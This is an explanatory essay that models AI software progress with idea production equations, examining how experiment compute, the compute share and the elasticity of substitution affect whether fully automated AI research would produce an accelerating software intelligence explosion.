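# Where experiment compute enters equations of AI software progress

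## The idea production equation and the uses of compute in AI research

Economists who study long-run growth describe technical progress with an idea production equation, which relates the rate at which people find new ideas to the number of people searching and the stock of existing ideas. Charles I. Jones published the most widely used version in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. More recently, economists and AI researchers have applied it to AI software, meaning the algorithms, training methods, data and code that determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, or compute.

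The prospect of automated AI research has drawn interest to the idea production equation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI already writes most of the code at the companies developing it. If AI came to do the rest of the research, better software would mean more and better automated researchers, who would improve the software again. Some people expect this loop to end in a software intelligence explosion, which is very rapid AI progress driven by software improvements without more hardware. Others expect it to stall for lack of compute, because researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which requires chips.

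The modellers all start from an equation without compute, and much of this disagreement is about where to add it. Some make compute a second input alongside researchers. Others treat it as something that raises the value of ideas already found, or as a minimum requirement for each experiment.

### The Jones equation

In its simplest form the equation is

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · L^λ

- A is the software level, meaning how efficiently AI software uses compute. If A doubles, half the training compute reaches the same capability.
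- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is research labour: human researchers plus automated ones, counted in human equivalents.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale.
- φ (phi) is the effect of past ideas on the search for new ones.
- λ (lambda) is the effect of research effort. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, for instance because they duplicate one another's work.

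Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. On that measure, A rose about 700-fold.

Many papers write the exponent on A as 1−β instead of φ, so a φ of 0.6 appears there as a β of 0.4, and a *larger* β means progress gets harder faster. Jones (2021) admits in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* to going back and forth between the two. The notation for compute also varies, with K standing for experiment compute in some papers and inference compute in others.

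Jones wrote the 1995 equation to correct a model that Paul Romer had published in 1990. In Romer's version, φ and λ both equal 1. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of ideas equal to θ · L, so a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth, and doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones (2019) recounts that the resources going into research had grown exponentially for decades, which should have made growth surge under Romer's equation, but productivity growth had stayed roughly stable.

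Letting φ fall below 1 removes the problem. The growth rate becomes

(dA/dt)/A = θ · L^λ / A^(1−φ)

and the denominator now rises along with A. A research team of constant size delivers smaller and smaller percentage gains, which is what economists mean when they say that ideas get harder to find. The phrase is about percentages. With φ between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help, in that each researcher adds more to A in absolute terms than a predecessor did, though less than proportionally more. Only when φ is negative do the absolute gains shrink too.

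Jones reviews evidence of both cases. For Moore's law, the long run of doublings in the number of transistors on a chip, the estimate of φ is about 0.8. Even with φ that high, doubling chip density eventually took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the estimate is about −2, assuming λ is 1.

### Returns to research

Neither exponent is easy to measure, but one combination of them is within reach. Suppose software has been improving at a steady rate. Then the ratio L^λ / A^(1−φ) must have stayed constant, so its top and bottom must have grown equally fast. Write g_L for the growth rate of labour and g_A for the growth rate of software. The top grows at λ · g_L and the bottom at (1−φ) · g_A. Setting the two equal gives

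g_A / g_L = λ / (1−φ) = r

This ratio, r, is the returns to research, the number of doublings of A that one doubling of research effort eventually produces. Doubling research effort immediately raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^λ, but the pace then falls back as the remaining ideas get harder to find. The level of software ends up 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimate that OpenAI's staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year after late 2022, or about 2.3-fold annually, and that the software efficiency of language models grew at 1.1, or about threefold. Under the formula, dividing 1.1 by 0.85 gives an r of roughly 1.3. This calculation assumes that software progress was steady, which Ho and Whitfill think is plausible but weakly supported.

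### When AI does the research

In ordinary industries A and L are separate things. A better seed doesn't breed more agronomists. Automated research joins them, because the product of the research is also the researcher. Labour becomes

L = H + A · (inference compute) / c

where H is human labour, inference compute is the compute spent on running trained models, and c is the compute that one automated researcher needs when A equals 1. As A rises, each automated researcher needs less, and the same chips run more of them.

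Once automated researchers far outnumber humans, H hardly matters and L is proportional to A. Substituting that into the Jones equation, with inference compute fixed, turns A^φ · L^λ into a constant times A^(φ+λ), so the growth rate is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). If φ + λ is above 1, every improvement in software raises the growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating even though human labour and compute stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. If φ + λ is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if it is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. The condition φ + λ > 1 is equivalent to λ > 1−φ, and so to r > 1, which is why so much of the debate is about whether r exceeds 1.

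The loop is weaker while humans still do much of the research. A 1% rise in A then raises total labour by less than 1%, in proportion to the automated share. If φ and λ are both 0.6, the loop sustains itself only once automated researchers supply more than two-thirds of research labour.

In a toy model from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each doubling lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers. If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, from 2 to 6 to 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If the number rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months.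 Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but only in the first do they get harder faster than the workforce grows.

Apart from compute, the history of research automation is a reason for caution about this step. Jones notes that microscopes, computers and DNA sequencing machines have already automated parts of research, and that a century of such tools has not raised US growth rates, although growth might have slowed without them.

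The other concerns the claim that L rises in proportion to A, which holds exactly when A measures the efficiency of *running* models. A usually measures the efficiency of *training* them, and gains in training efficiency produce smarter models more than extra copies. Ho and Whitfill therefore have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises linearly with training efficiency, as do Chan and colleagues. Chan and colleagues call this assumption questionable, and it could underestimate the gain, since mediocre researchers, however many there are, may be unable to replace one brilliant one.

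### Three uses of compute

AI developers use compute for research in three ways, and each affects progress by a different route.

Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas by training a model, usually a small one, with some change and seeing whether the change helped. Final training runs produce the models that a company releases or uses, and so convert the current software level into capability. Inference compute runs the finished models, including any automated researchers.

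There are few public figures on the split. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference. That share is probably changing fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

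The equation so far includes inference compute as part of L. It includes final training compute implicitly, because a higher A yields a more capable model for a fixed training budget. It does not include experiment compute, which was apparently the largest use of compute in 2024.

That is a strange omission, because AI researchers settle most questions by experiment. They seldom know whether a promising change to a training algorithm works until someone has trained a model with it. If a laboratory had ten times the researchers and the same chips, each researcher would have a tenth as many chips for testing ideas. While developers were expanding their staff and their chips together, leaving one out of the equation did limited harm, since the growth of either could represent the growth of both. Full automation would quickly make labour abundant, but not chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will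 Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far one can replace the other, using data from four AI companies.

### A common test case

The competing equations are easiest to compare on a single scenario. In the one used here, research labour rises 1,000-fold while experiment compute stays fixed, with φ = 0.6 and λ = 0.6, so r = 1.5. For equations that also have a compute share (the weight of experiment compute in research effort), that share is two-thirds. These values are illustrative.

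A thousandfold rise is not outlandish. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a human researcher's daily work is equivalent to about 500,000 tokens. OpenAI could therefore match the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands whom frontier companies employ now. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computation to run than today's systems. Forethought warns that the first of them may need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people at first.

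Two properties of any equation matter in this scenario. The first jump is the factor by which the pace of software progress rises as soon as labour becomes abundant. Persistence is whether progress then speeds up further or fades.

With labour alone in the equation, the first jump is 1,000^0.6, or about 63. Progress then keeps accelerating because φ + λ = 1.2, which is above 1. Each doubling of A takes about 13% less time than the one before.

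Taken literally, these numbers imply that if software efficiency was tripling every year beforehand, its doubling time would drop from about seven and a half months to three and a half days, and A would reach infinity in under four weeks. Ho and Whitfill object that the Jones equation has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Jones built the equation for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has checked whether it holds for a jump close to a thousandfold. The 63 is better read as a benchmark for the other equations than as a forecast.

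The two results also depend on different parameters. In the labour-only equation the first jump depends on λ alone, whereas r settles whether growth accelerates. Very different first jumps are therefore compatible with the same r:

| λ | φ | r | First jump from 1,000-fold labour | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | about 8 | 93% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 63 | 87% |
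| 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 79% |

So a good estimate of r, if one existed, would tell us the direction of travel and very little about the initial speed.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers in each field as a proxy for research effort and compared it with existing estimates of how fast that field's software had improved. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest.

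These estimates are very uncertain, though. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would fade. Earlier work by Epoch AI, which Forethought summarises, gave similar results. Its estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and its central estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems.

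Chan and colleagues calculated how fast software would improve if the newer figures held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so φ is almost exactly zero. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly today's pace and assumes no initial jump in speed from automation, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

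The λ of 1.40 is doubtful because it implies that doubling the researchers *more* than doubles the pace, and in the test case it would give a first jump of about 16,000. Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They hope the data can estimate the ratio r tolerably well even though the data cannot separate λ from φ. If so, the data provide some evidence about persistence but almost none about the first jump.

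The ratio has problems of its own, which bias it in different directions. Paper counts miss ideas that cross between fields. For example, the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has a component that came from computer vision. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting those would raise r.

The most serious bias probably runs in the other direction. All the data come from years when compute was growing fast, and some advances, such as the Transformer, help mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues accept that the estimates may credit software research with gains that more compute produced or made possible, in which case r would be lower if compute stopped growing.

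The estimate of r for OpenAI depends on how research effort is defined. With staff as the only input, r came to about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill also give a growth rate for the company's compute spending of 1.3 a year in continuous terms, which is faster than its staff growth. If compute has a weight of two-thirds in research effort, as they assume, the same division gives an r of a little under 1.

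## Compute as a co-input with researchers

The estimate of r for OpenAI dropped from 1.3 to a little under 1 once compute counted towards research effort. To bring the same idea into the Jones equation, modellers replace labour with a mixture of labour and experiment compute. The usual starting point is the Cobb-Douglas function, which the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas published in 1928 to describe how labour and capital together produce output. The equation becomes

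dA/dt = θ · A^φ · (K^γ · L^(1−γ))^λ

K is experiment compute, and the bracketed term is research effort. The compute share, γ (gamma), is the weight of compute in that effort, and labour has the remaining weight, 1−γ. If γ is 0, the equation reduces to the labour-only one.

Because the weights add up to 1, doubling both researchers and chips doubles research effort. Doubling only the researchers raises effort by just 26% if γ is two-thirds. Researchers can make up for missing chips, but with the same γ, a laboratory that lost half its compute would need four times as many researchers to get as much done, and one that lost nine-tenths would need a hundred times as many.

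Replacing compute with labour would mean more careful work. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggest that abundant automated researchers could remove bugs before an experiment starts, think harder about which experiments are worth running, and stop each run as soon as the important results are in. They could also run smaller experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of its training compute.

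### The condition for acceleration

Multiplying out the bracket shows what compute does to the equation:

dA/dt = θ · K^(γλ) · A^φ · L^((1−γ)λ)

While K stays fixed, K^(γλ) is just a constant. What remains is the Jones equation with a smaller exponent on labour, (1−γ)λ instead of λ, and the earlier results carry over with that one change. Once automated researchers do nearly all the work, progress keeps accelerating if

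φ + (1−γ)λ > 1

Moving φ to the right and dividing by 1−φ turns this into (1−γ) · r > 1. Solving for γ then gives the largest compute share that still allows acceleration:

γ < 1 − 1/r

This is because the feedback loop increases only labour. Each doubling of research effort still produces r doublings of software, but doubling labour now produces only a fraction, 1−γ, of a doubling of effort.

The critical compute share is about 0.17 for an r of 1.2, 0.33 for 1.5, and 0.47 for 1.9. These values of r span the central estimates from paper counts, so even at the most favourable of them, acceleration requires compute to make up less than half of research effort.

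Whitfill and Wu derive the same condition as a borderline case. If researchers can replace compute more easily than the Cobb-Douglas function allows, the factor 1−γ drops out and the condition goes back to r > 1. Anyone who compares r with 1 without correcting for fixed compute therefore assumes that researchers can replace compute this easily.

In the common test case, γ is two-thirds, double the critical share for an r of 1.5. This lowers labour's exponent from 0.6 to 0.2, so a 1,000-fold rise in labour speeds up progress by a factor of 1,000^0.2, or about 4, compared with 63 in the labour-only equation. Because φ + (1−γ)λ is 0.8, each doubling of A takes about 15% longer than the one before.

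The faster pace fades slowly, though. If software had been tripling every year, it would improve about 23-fold in the first year after the jump, 7-fold in the second and 4-fold in the third. The pace would take almost three and a half years to fall back to its old level, and by then A would have risen 1,000-fold.

Other compute shares give the following results, with φ and λ still at 0.6:

| Compute share γ | Labour's exponent | First jump from 1,000-fold labour | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
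|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | about 63 | 87% |
| 0.20 | 0.48 | about 28 | 95% |
| 0.33 | 0.40 | about 16 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | about 8 | 107% |
| 0.67 | 0.20 | about 4 | 115% |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | about 3 | 119% |

A higher compute share makes the first jump smaller and the feedback loop weaker, so a good estimate of γ would help predict both.

### Reading the compute share from spending

We may be able to infer γ, which we can't observe directly, from a laboratory's budget. A laboratory that wanted a given amount of research effort for the least money would shift spending between salaries and chips until the last dollar spent on each added the same amount of effort.

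Using 1% more compute costs 1% of the compute bill and raises research effort by γ%, while using 1% more labour costs 1% of the salary bill and raises effort by (1−γ)%. The last dollar spent on each input is equally productive only when the compute and salary bills are in the ratio γ to 1−γ, which makes compute's share of research spending γ. The exponent λ doesn't affect this share, because it applies to research effort as a whole.

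Cunningham and colleagues derive the result for any function in which doubling all inputs doubles research effort, so it doesn't depend on the Cobb-Douglas form. The Cobb-Douglas form adds the assumption that γ stays the same however the mix of inputs changes. That is a large assumption when the budget of a company with a few thousand researchers is used to predict what would happen with a thousand times as many.

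In most fields of research, salaries are the bigger cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same function to technological research in general, combining cognitive labour with physical labour and capital. (There γ is the weight of cognitive labour, the reverse of its meaning here.) The paper calibrates the weights using US National Science Foundation data in which labour accounts for about 70% of research spending, leaving a weight of 0.3 for everything else. Acceleration would require an r above 1.4 if the fixed input had a weight of 0.3, and above 3 if it had a weight of two-thirds, roughly the figure for AI laboratories.

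### The calibration for OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill estimate the compute share from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. These figures give 59%. A more detailed calculation, which counts only research staff but includes their equity and a broader set of research costs, gives about 75%. They use the average, 67%.

This calculation uses the same growth rates as the earlier estimates of r: 1.3 a year for compute spending, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. Weighting compute spending by two-thirds and staff by one-third gives a growth rate of 1.15 for research effort. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

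The r of 0.96 is the return on doubling researchers and chips together. With chips fixed, the return is (1−γ) · r, where γ is the compute share. A compute share of two-thirds makes it 0.32, and using 59% or 75% instead changes it only to 0.40 or 0.23. If the growth rates are right, the compute share would have to be below about 0.16 for progress to accelerate.

Ho and Whitfill apply the same threefold cut to their estimates from paper counts. The central estimates fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, well below 1. The cut doesn't quite rule out acceleration, because the 90% interval for language models originally reached 3.21, and a third of that is 1.07.

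The software growth rate is a weaker point in this calibration than the compute share. Cunningham and colleagues assume that researchers, chips and algorithmic efficiency each tripled every year, which makes r exactly 1. (When all inputs grow equally fast, their weights don't affect r.) But the threefold efficiency figure covers only pretraining, the long first phase of training, and they also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for software as a whole. Tenfold growth would raise r to about 2.1 and the critical compute share to 0.52. A compute share of one-half would then be below the critical share, though two-thirds would still exceed it.

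Cunningham and colleagues also give a calibration that doesn't assume labour rises in proportion to A. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate how much research effort rises with each extra point. With r at 1, research effort would have to rise by about 15% per point for acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models had made them four times as productive, and Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Together these figures imply a rise of 9% per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They also think the return per point is increasing, so the loop could become self-sustaining later.

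### Does spending overstate the role of compute?

γ can be inferred from a laboratory's budget only if the laboratory can buy as much of each input as it wants at a known price, and buys it for this year's research. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even if a firm isn't minimising its costs, its spending still reflects what it *believes* each input is worth. The compute share is therefore informative, but less precise than a figure like 0.67 implies.

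AI companies depart from the textbook case in several ways, most of which would make compute look more important than it is. A company that doubles its staff every year may have too few managers to train new hires, and so employ fewer researchers than it would like at the going wage. It may buy chips to serve customers or prepare for automated research rather than to run current experiments. Some compute also comes through partnerships such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic, perhaps not at market prices.

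One informal guess about Anthropic is that doubling its researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. These numbers give exponents of 0.58 for labour and 0.24 for compute, so the compute share is 0.29, even though Anthropic spends more on compute than on researchers. With those exponents, a 1,000-fold rise in labour would speed up progress about 57-fold, and an r of just over 1.4 would be enough for acceleration. The two starting numbers are guesses, but they aren't absurd, and they lead to a very different forecast from the one based on spending.

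Researchers' own judgements about compute mostly fall between these extremes. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden collect several in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The *AI 2027* forecasters interviewed AI researchers, who thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. From this and a few other assumptions, the forecasters estimated that replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, would speed up software progress 21-fold.

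Their numbers correspond to a compute exponent of about 0.43, and other modellers use a round 0.5. With an exponent of 0.43, a fivefold cut in compute would halve the pace of an unchanged team. If 0.43 and 0.5 are treated as compute shares, r would have to be above 1.75 and 2 respectively, so progress in the test case would fade even with these more generous figures.

Another survey put the same scenario to five researchers. Their direct estimates of the overall speed-up translate into software progress about 10 times as fast, while their separate estimates of each source of the speed-up translate into 28 times. If λ is 0.6, a 10-fold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies a compute share of 0.44, and a 28-fold speed-up implies 0.18. Changing how the question was asked therefore shifted the implied share by more than the width of the range that Ho and Whitfill considered for OpenAI.

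I'd put more weight on budgets than on these answers if companies' motives for buying chips were clearer. As it is, a compute share anywhere from 0.3 to 0.75 seems defensible. With an r of 1.5 or more, progress could accelerate or fade depending on where the share falls in that range.

### Forecasts that use this form

Eth and Davidson don't include compute in their equation. They estimate r at 1 to 4 from historical data, with allowances for improvements that the usual efficiency measures miss. They then lower it by judgement to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would be fixed. The Cobb-Douglas form would also halve r if the compute share were a half and compute had previously grown as fast as research labour. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware is the only obstacle, but that nobody can be confident either way.

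Davidson and Houlden write out the Cobb-Douglas form in full. Their middle estimates are a compute share of 0.5, a λ of 0.6 and a φ of 0.75, which put φ + (1−γ)λ at 1.05, just above the threshold. Equivalently, (1−γ) · r is 1.2. They reach that number in steps:

1. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision.
2. They double it to 2.8, because better training efficiency produces smarter models as well as more copies.
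3. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after a model's initial training.
4. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing.
5. They lower it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware.
6. They lower it to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI can do all the research.

The fourth step accounts for experiment compute by lowering the figure from 4 to 3, a much smaller reduction than the Cobb-Douglas form would suggest. If compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, a compute share of 0.5 would credit half of past progress to compute, and the 4 would become 2. After the remaining steps, the final figure would be about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start.

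Davidson and Houlden make the smaller cut because they think the most valuable experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. Since those training runs grew along with the supply of chips, laboratories could not run more such experiments than before, so the growth of compute may have contributed less to past progress than it appears. They add that work done after initial training depends less on large experiments. Their forecast of acceleration therefore relies on a judgement about experiments that is not part of the equation.

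Their estimate of the first jump is also higher than the equation gives. They consider the same 900-fold rise in labour as in the surveys, but apply λ only to the benefit of extra researchers working in parallel, because they argue that faster thinking doesn't duplicate work. Thirty times as many researchers then speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thirty times the thinking speed adds a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total of 15. Applying λ to everything, as in the main equation, gives 900^0.3, or 7.7. They settle on a median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

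For the forecast, they run many simulations with values drawn from ranges around these estimates. They let (1−γ) · r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, which makes progress accelerate at first in about 60% of cases. They also assume that software has a limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated research systems, and that returns decline steadily on the way there. On the middle estimates, returns fall below 1 and progress starts to slow after software has covered a sixth of that distance on a logarithmic scale.

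In the simulations, the probability that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year is about 60%, and the probability for at least ten years is about 20%. For fitting the same amounts of progress into four months, the probabilities are about 40% and 10%. These are years of *total* progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of total progress amount to six years of software progress.

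In a variant where automation speeds up research gradually over five years, the probability of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Most of the increase probably comes from the variant's assumptions of higher returns and more distant limits.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. The compute share, γ, is also hard to vary because the simulations draw (1−γ) · r as a single number. Someone who accepts their other estimates but thinks γ is two-thirds would have to lower that number from 1.2 to 0.8, which changes the middle forecast from gradual acceleration to gradual slowdown.

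### Unlimited labour, unlimited speed

In the Cobb-Douglas form, a shortage of compute slows progress but does not cap its speed. As long as labour's exponent is above zero, enough researchers can produce any pace. In the test case, a million-fold rise in labour speeds up progress 16-fold, and a billion-fold rise speeds it up 63-fold. The speed-up is immediate, as in the labour-only equation.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips. If the number of researchers rose a billion-fold and the number of chips stayed the same, ten million researchers would share each chip, and doubling their number would still raise the pace of progress by 15%. It's hard to see what the added researchers would do. Better planning can save a great deal of compute, but only until researchers have planned every experiment as well as possible.

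How much this matters depends on the compute share. At two-thirds, a 10-fold speed-up takes 100,000 times the labour, so the equation gives modest speed-ups for any plausible increase in labour. At 0.29, as in the guess about Anthropic, a 1,000-fold increase in labour gives a 57-fold speed-up. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a function that makes compute only somewhat harder to replace would cap the speed-up from *unlimited* labour at about 30-fold.

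## When researchers cannot fully replace compute

The Cobb-Douglas form puts no upper limit on the speed of software progress, because offsetting a 1% cut in compute always takes the same percentage increase in labour, however few chips there are per researcher. In the constant-elasticity form, or CES, the required increase can grow as chips become scarce.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use more chips per researcher, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises. The CES form allows any value of σ, as long as it stays the same for every mix of inputs. Research effort, F, is then

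F = (γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and the idea production equation becomes dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ. The exponent ρ (rho) is another way of writing σ, since ρ = (σ−1)/σ and σ = 1/(1−ρ).

As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. The inputs are substitutes when ρ is positive (σ above 1) and complements when ρ is negative (σ below 1). In the extreme case of σ = 0, the scarcer input alone determines research effort, so if chips are the scarcer input, adding researchers alone does not increase it.

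The arithmetic is simplest if K and L both equal 1 just before labour becomes abundant, which makes F equal 1 as well. The compute share then equals γ at that starting point, and it changes as labour grows unless σ is exactly 1.

### The ceiling and the conditions for acceleration

Suppose ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1. L^ρ is then 1 divided by the fifth root of L. It falls to 0.25 when labour has risen a thousandfold and to 0.06 when it has risen a millionfold. In the limit the labour term disappears, leaving

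F → γ^(1/ρ) · K

This is the ceiling on research effort. It is finite for any negative ρ and proportional to K, so only more compute can raise it. The ceiling on the pace of progress is the same quantity raised to the power λ.

Whitfill and Wu derive what this means for growth after full automation, when L rises in proportion to A:

- **σ below 1:** progress keeps accelerating only if φ > 1.
- **σ equal to 1:** it does so if φ + (1−γ)λ > 1, the Cobb-Douglas condition.
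- **σ above 1:** it does so if φ + λ > 1, the labour-only condition.

When σ is above 1, the labour term eventually outgrows the compute term, and research effort rises in proportion to labour. When σ is below 1, research effort can't rise past its ceiling, so only the effect of past ideas could still speed up growth. That would require φ to be above 1, but then a constant team of human researchers would already produce accelerating progress without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

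These conditions describe where progress ends up. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, acceleration at one moment doesn't imply acceleration forever, because the strength of the feedback loop can change. In the CES form it changes in a simple way. At any moment the Cobb-Douglas condition applies with labour's *current* weight, s, in place of 1−γ:

φ + s·λ > 1, where s = (1−γ)·L^ρ / (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)

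This is equivalent to s · r > 1. When ρ is negative, s shrinks towards 0 as labour grows, so progress can accelerate for a while and then fade.

### The test case with a ceiling

In the common test case with ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold rise in labour increases research effort to (0.667 + 0.333 × 0.25)^(−5), or about 4.2 times its old level. The pace of progress initially jumps to 4.2^0.6, or about 2.4 times its old level. Unlimited labour would raise effort to 1.5^5, or about 7.6 times its old level, and the pace to about 3.4 times, so most of the possible speed-up comes at once.

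Labour's weight has meanwhile dropped from a third to about 11%, so φ + s·λ is only 0.67. Each doubling of A takes 26% longer than the one before, rising towards 32% as research effort nears its ceiling. The pace returns to its old level when the difficulty of finding ideas cancels the extra effort, which happens at A^(1−φ) = F^λ, or A = F^r. If software had been tripling every year, the pace would return to that level after about a year and a half. A would have risen 12-fold by then, compared with 5-fold at the old pace. With the same compute share, the Cobb-Douglas form gave almost three and a half years and a 1,000-fold rise.

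The table gives results for other values of ρ. The third column uses equal weights and a λ of 1, the assumptions behind most published numbers.

| ρ | σ | Maximum speed with equal weights and λ = 1 | First jump in the test case | Maximum speed in the test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 11 |
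| 0 | 1 | no limit | 4.0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | no limit | 7.9 | no limit |

Raising ρ from −0.4 to 0 increases the first jump in the test case from 1.8 to only 4. The value of ρ has a much larger effect on what happens afterwards.

### A number borrowed from manufacturing

When Epoch AI raised this objection to a software intelligence explosion, it knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it cited Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.4. It argued that complementarity this strong would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Whitfill and Wu have since produced estimates of σ for AI research on both sides of 1, depending on how they count compute.

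Tom Davidson's reply, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, translates values of ρ into maximum speeds, as in the third column of the table. At ρ = −0.4, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress at most about 6 times as fast as it is today. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum between roughly 2 and 100 times today's speed.

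Davidson couldn't tell where Epoch AI's tenfold figure came from, but the equation gives a similar one. If "fizzling out" means returning to the old pace, A can rise by at most a factor equal to the ceiling on research effort raised to the power r. With ρ at −0.4 and r at 1.5, that factor is about 13 for equal weights and less than 5 for a compute share of two-thirds. Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore about right if its value for ρ is right, which is mostly what Davidson disputes.

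Estimates of ρ have to be extrapolated far beyond the data behind them. The studies typically observe the ratio of labour to capital varying about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. With equal weights on labour and capital, doubling labour raises research effort 1.41-fold if ρ is 0, 1.40-fold if it is −0.2 and 1.38-fold if it is −0.4. These results would be hard to tell apart by measuring only output. A thousandfold rise in labour raises research effort 32-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold for the same three values of ρ.

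This is a good reason to distrust −0.4, but not to prefer 0. The Cobb-Douglas form extrapolates just as far, and its prediction of unlimited speed is stranger than the one −0.4 gives. Without the manufacturing estimate, we have a wide range of values and little basis for choosing among them.

Davidson also argues that substitution gets easier with time. Economists tend to find higher values of ρ over longer periods, and the Cobb-Douglas form describes long-run growth well. Jones suggested in 2003 that this happens because firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. In manufacturing that takes years or decades. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise AI research in days or weeks, in which case ρ would look close to 0 almost from the start.

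That seems optimistic. A new method of doing AI research is itself an idea about AI, and researchers would have to test it by training models, which takes compute and time however fast they think. The long-run data also come from economies where capital kept accumulating, whereas here compute is fixed by assumption.

Davidson argues that labour could in principle replace compute entirely, because with infinitely many AI researchers, some of them could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson accepts that this is infeasible. The argument is also circular, because automated researchers run on chips too, and doing the arithmetic that way would use far more compute than running the network itself.

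### Smarter researchers and other routes

Manufacturing data can show the effect of adding workers to a factory, but not of making them much smarter or faster at thinking, and AI research would get all three changes. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how fast a company would progress if its researchers were all as good as its best employee, compared with if they were all as good as its median employee. The median guess was six times as fast.

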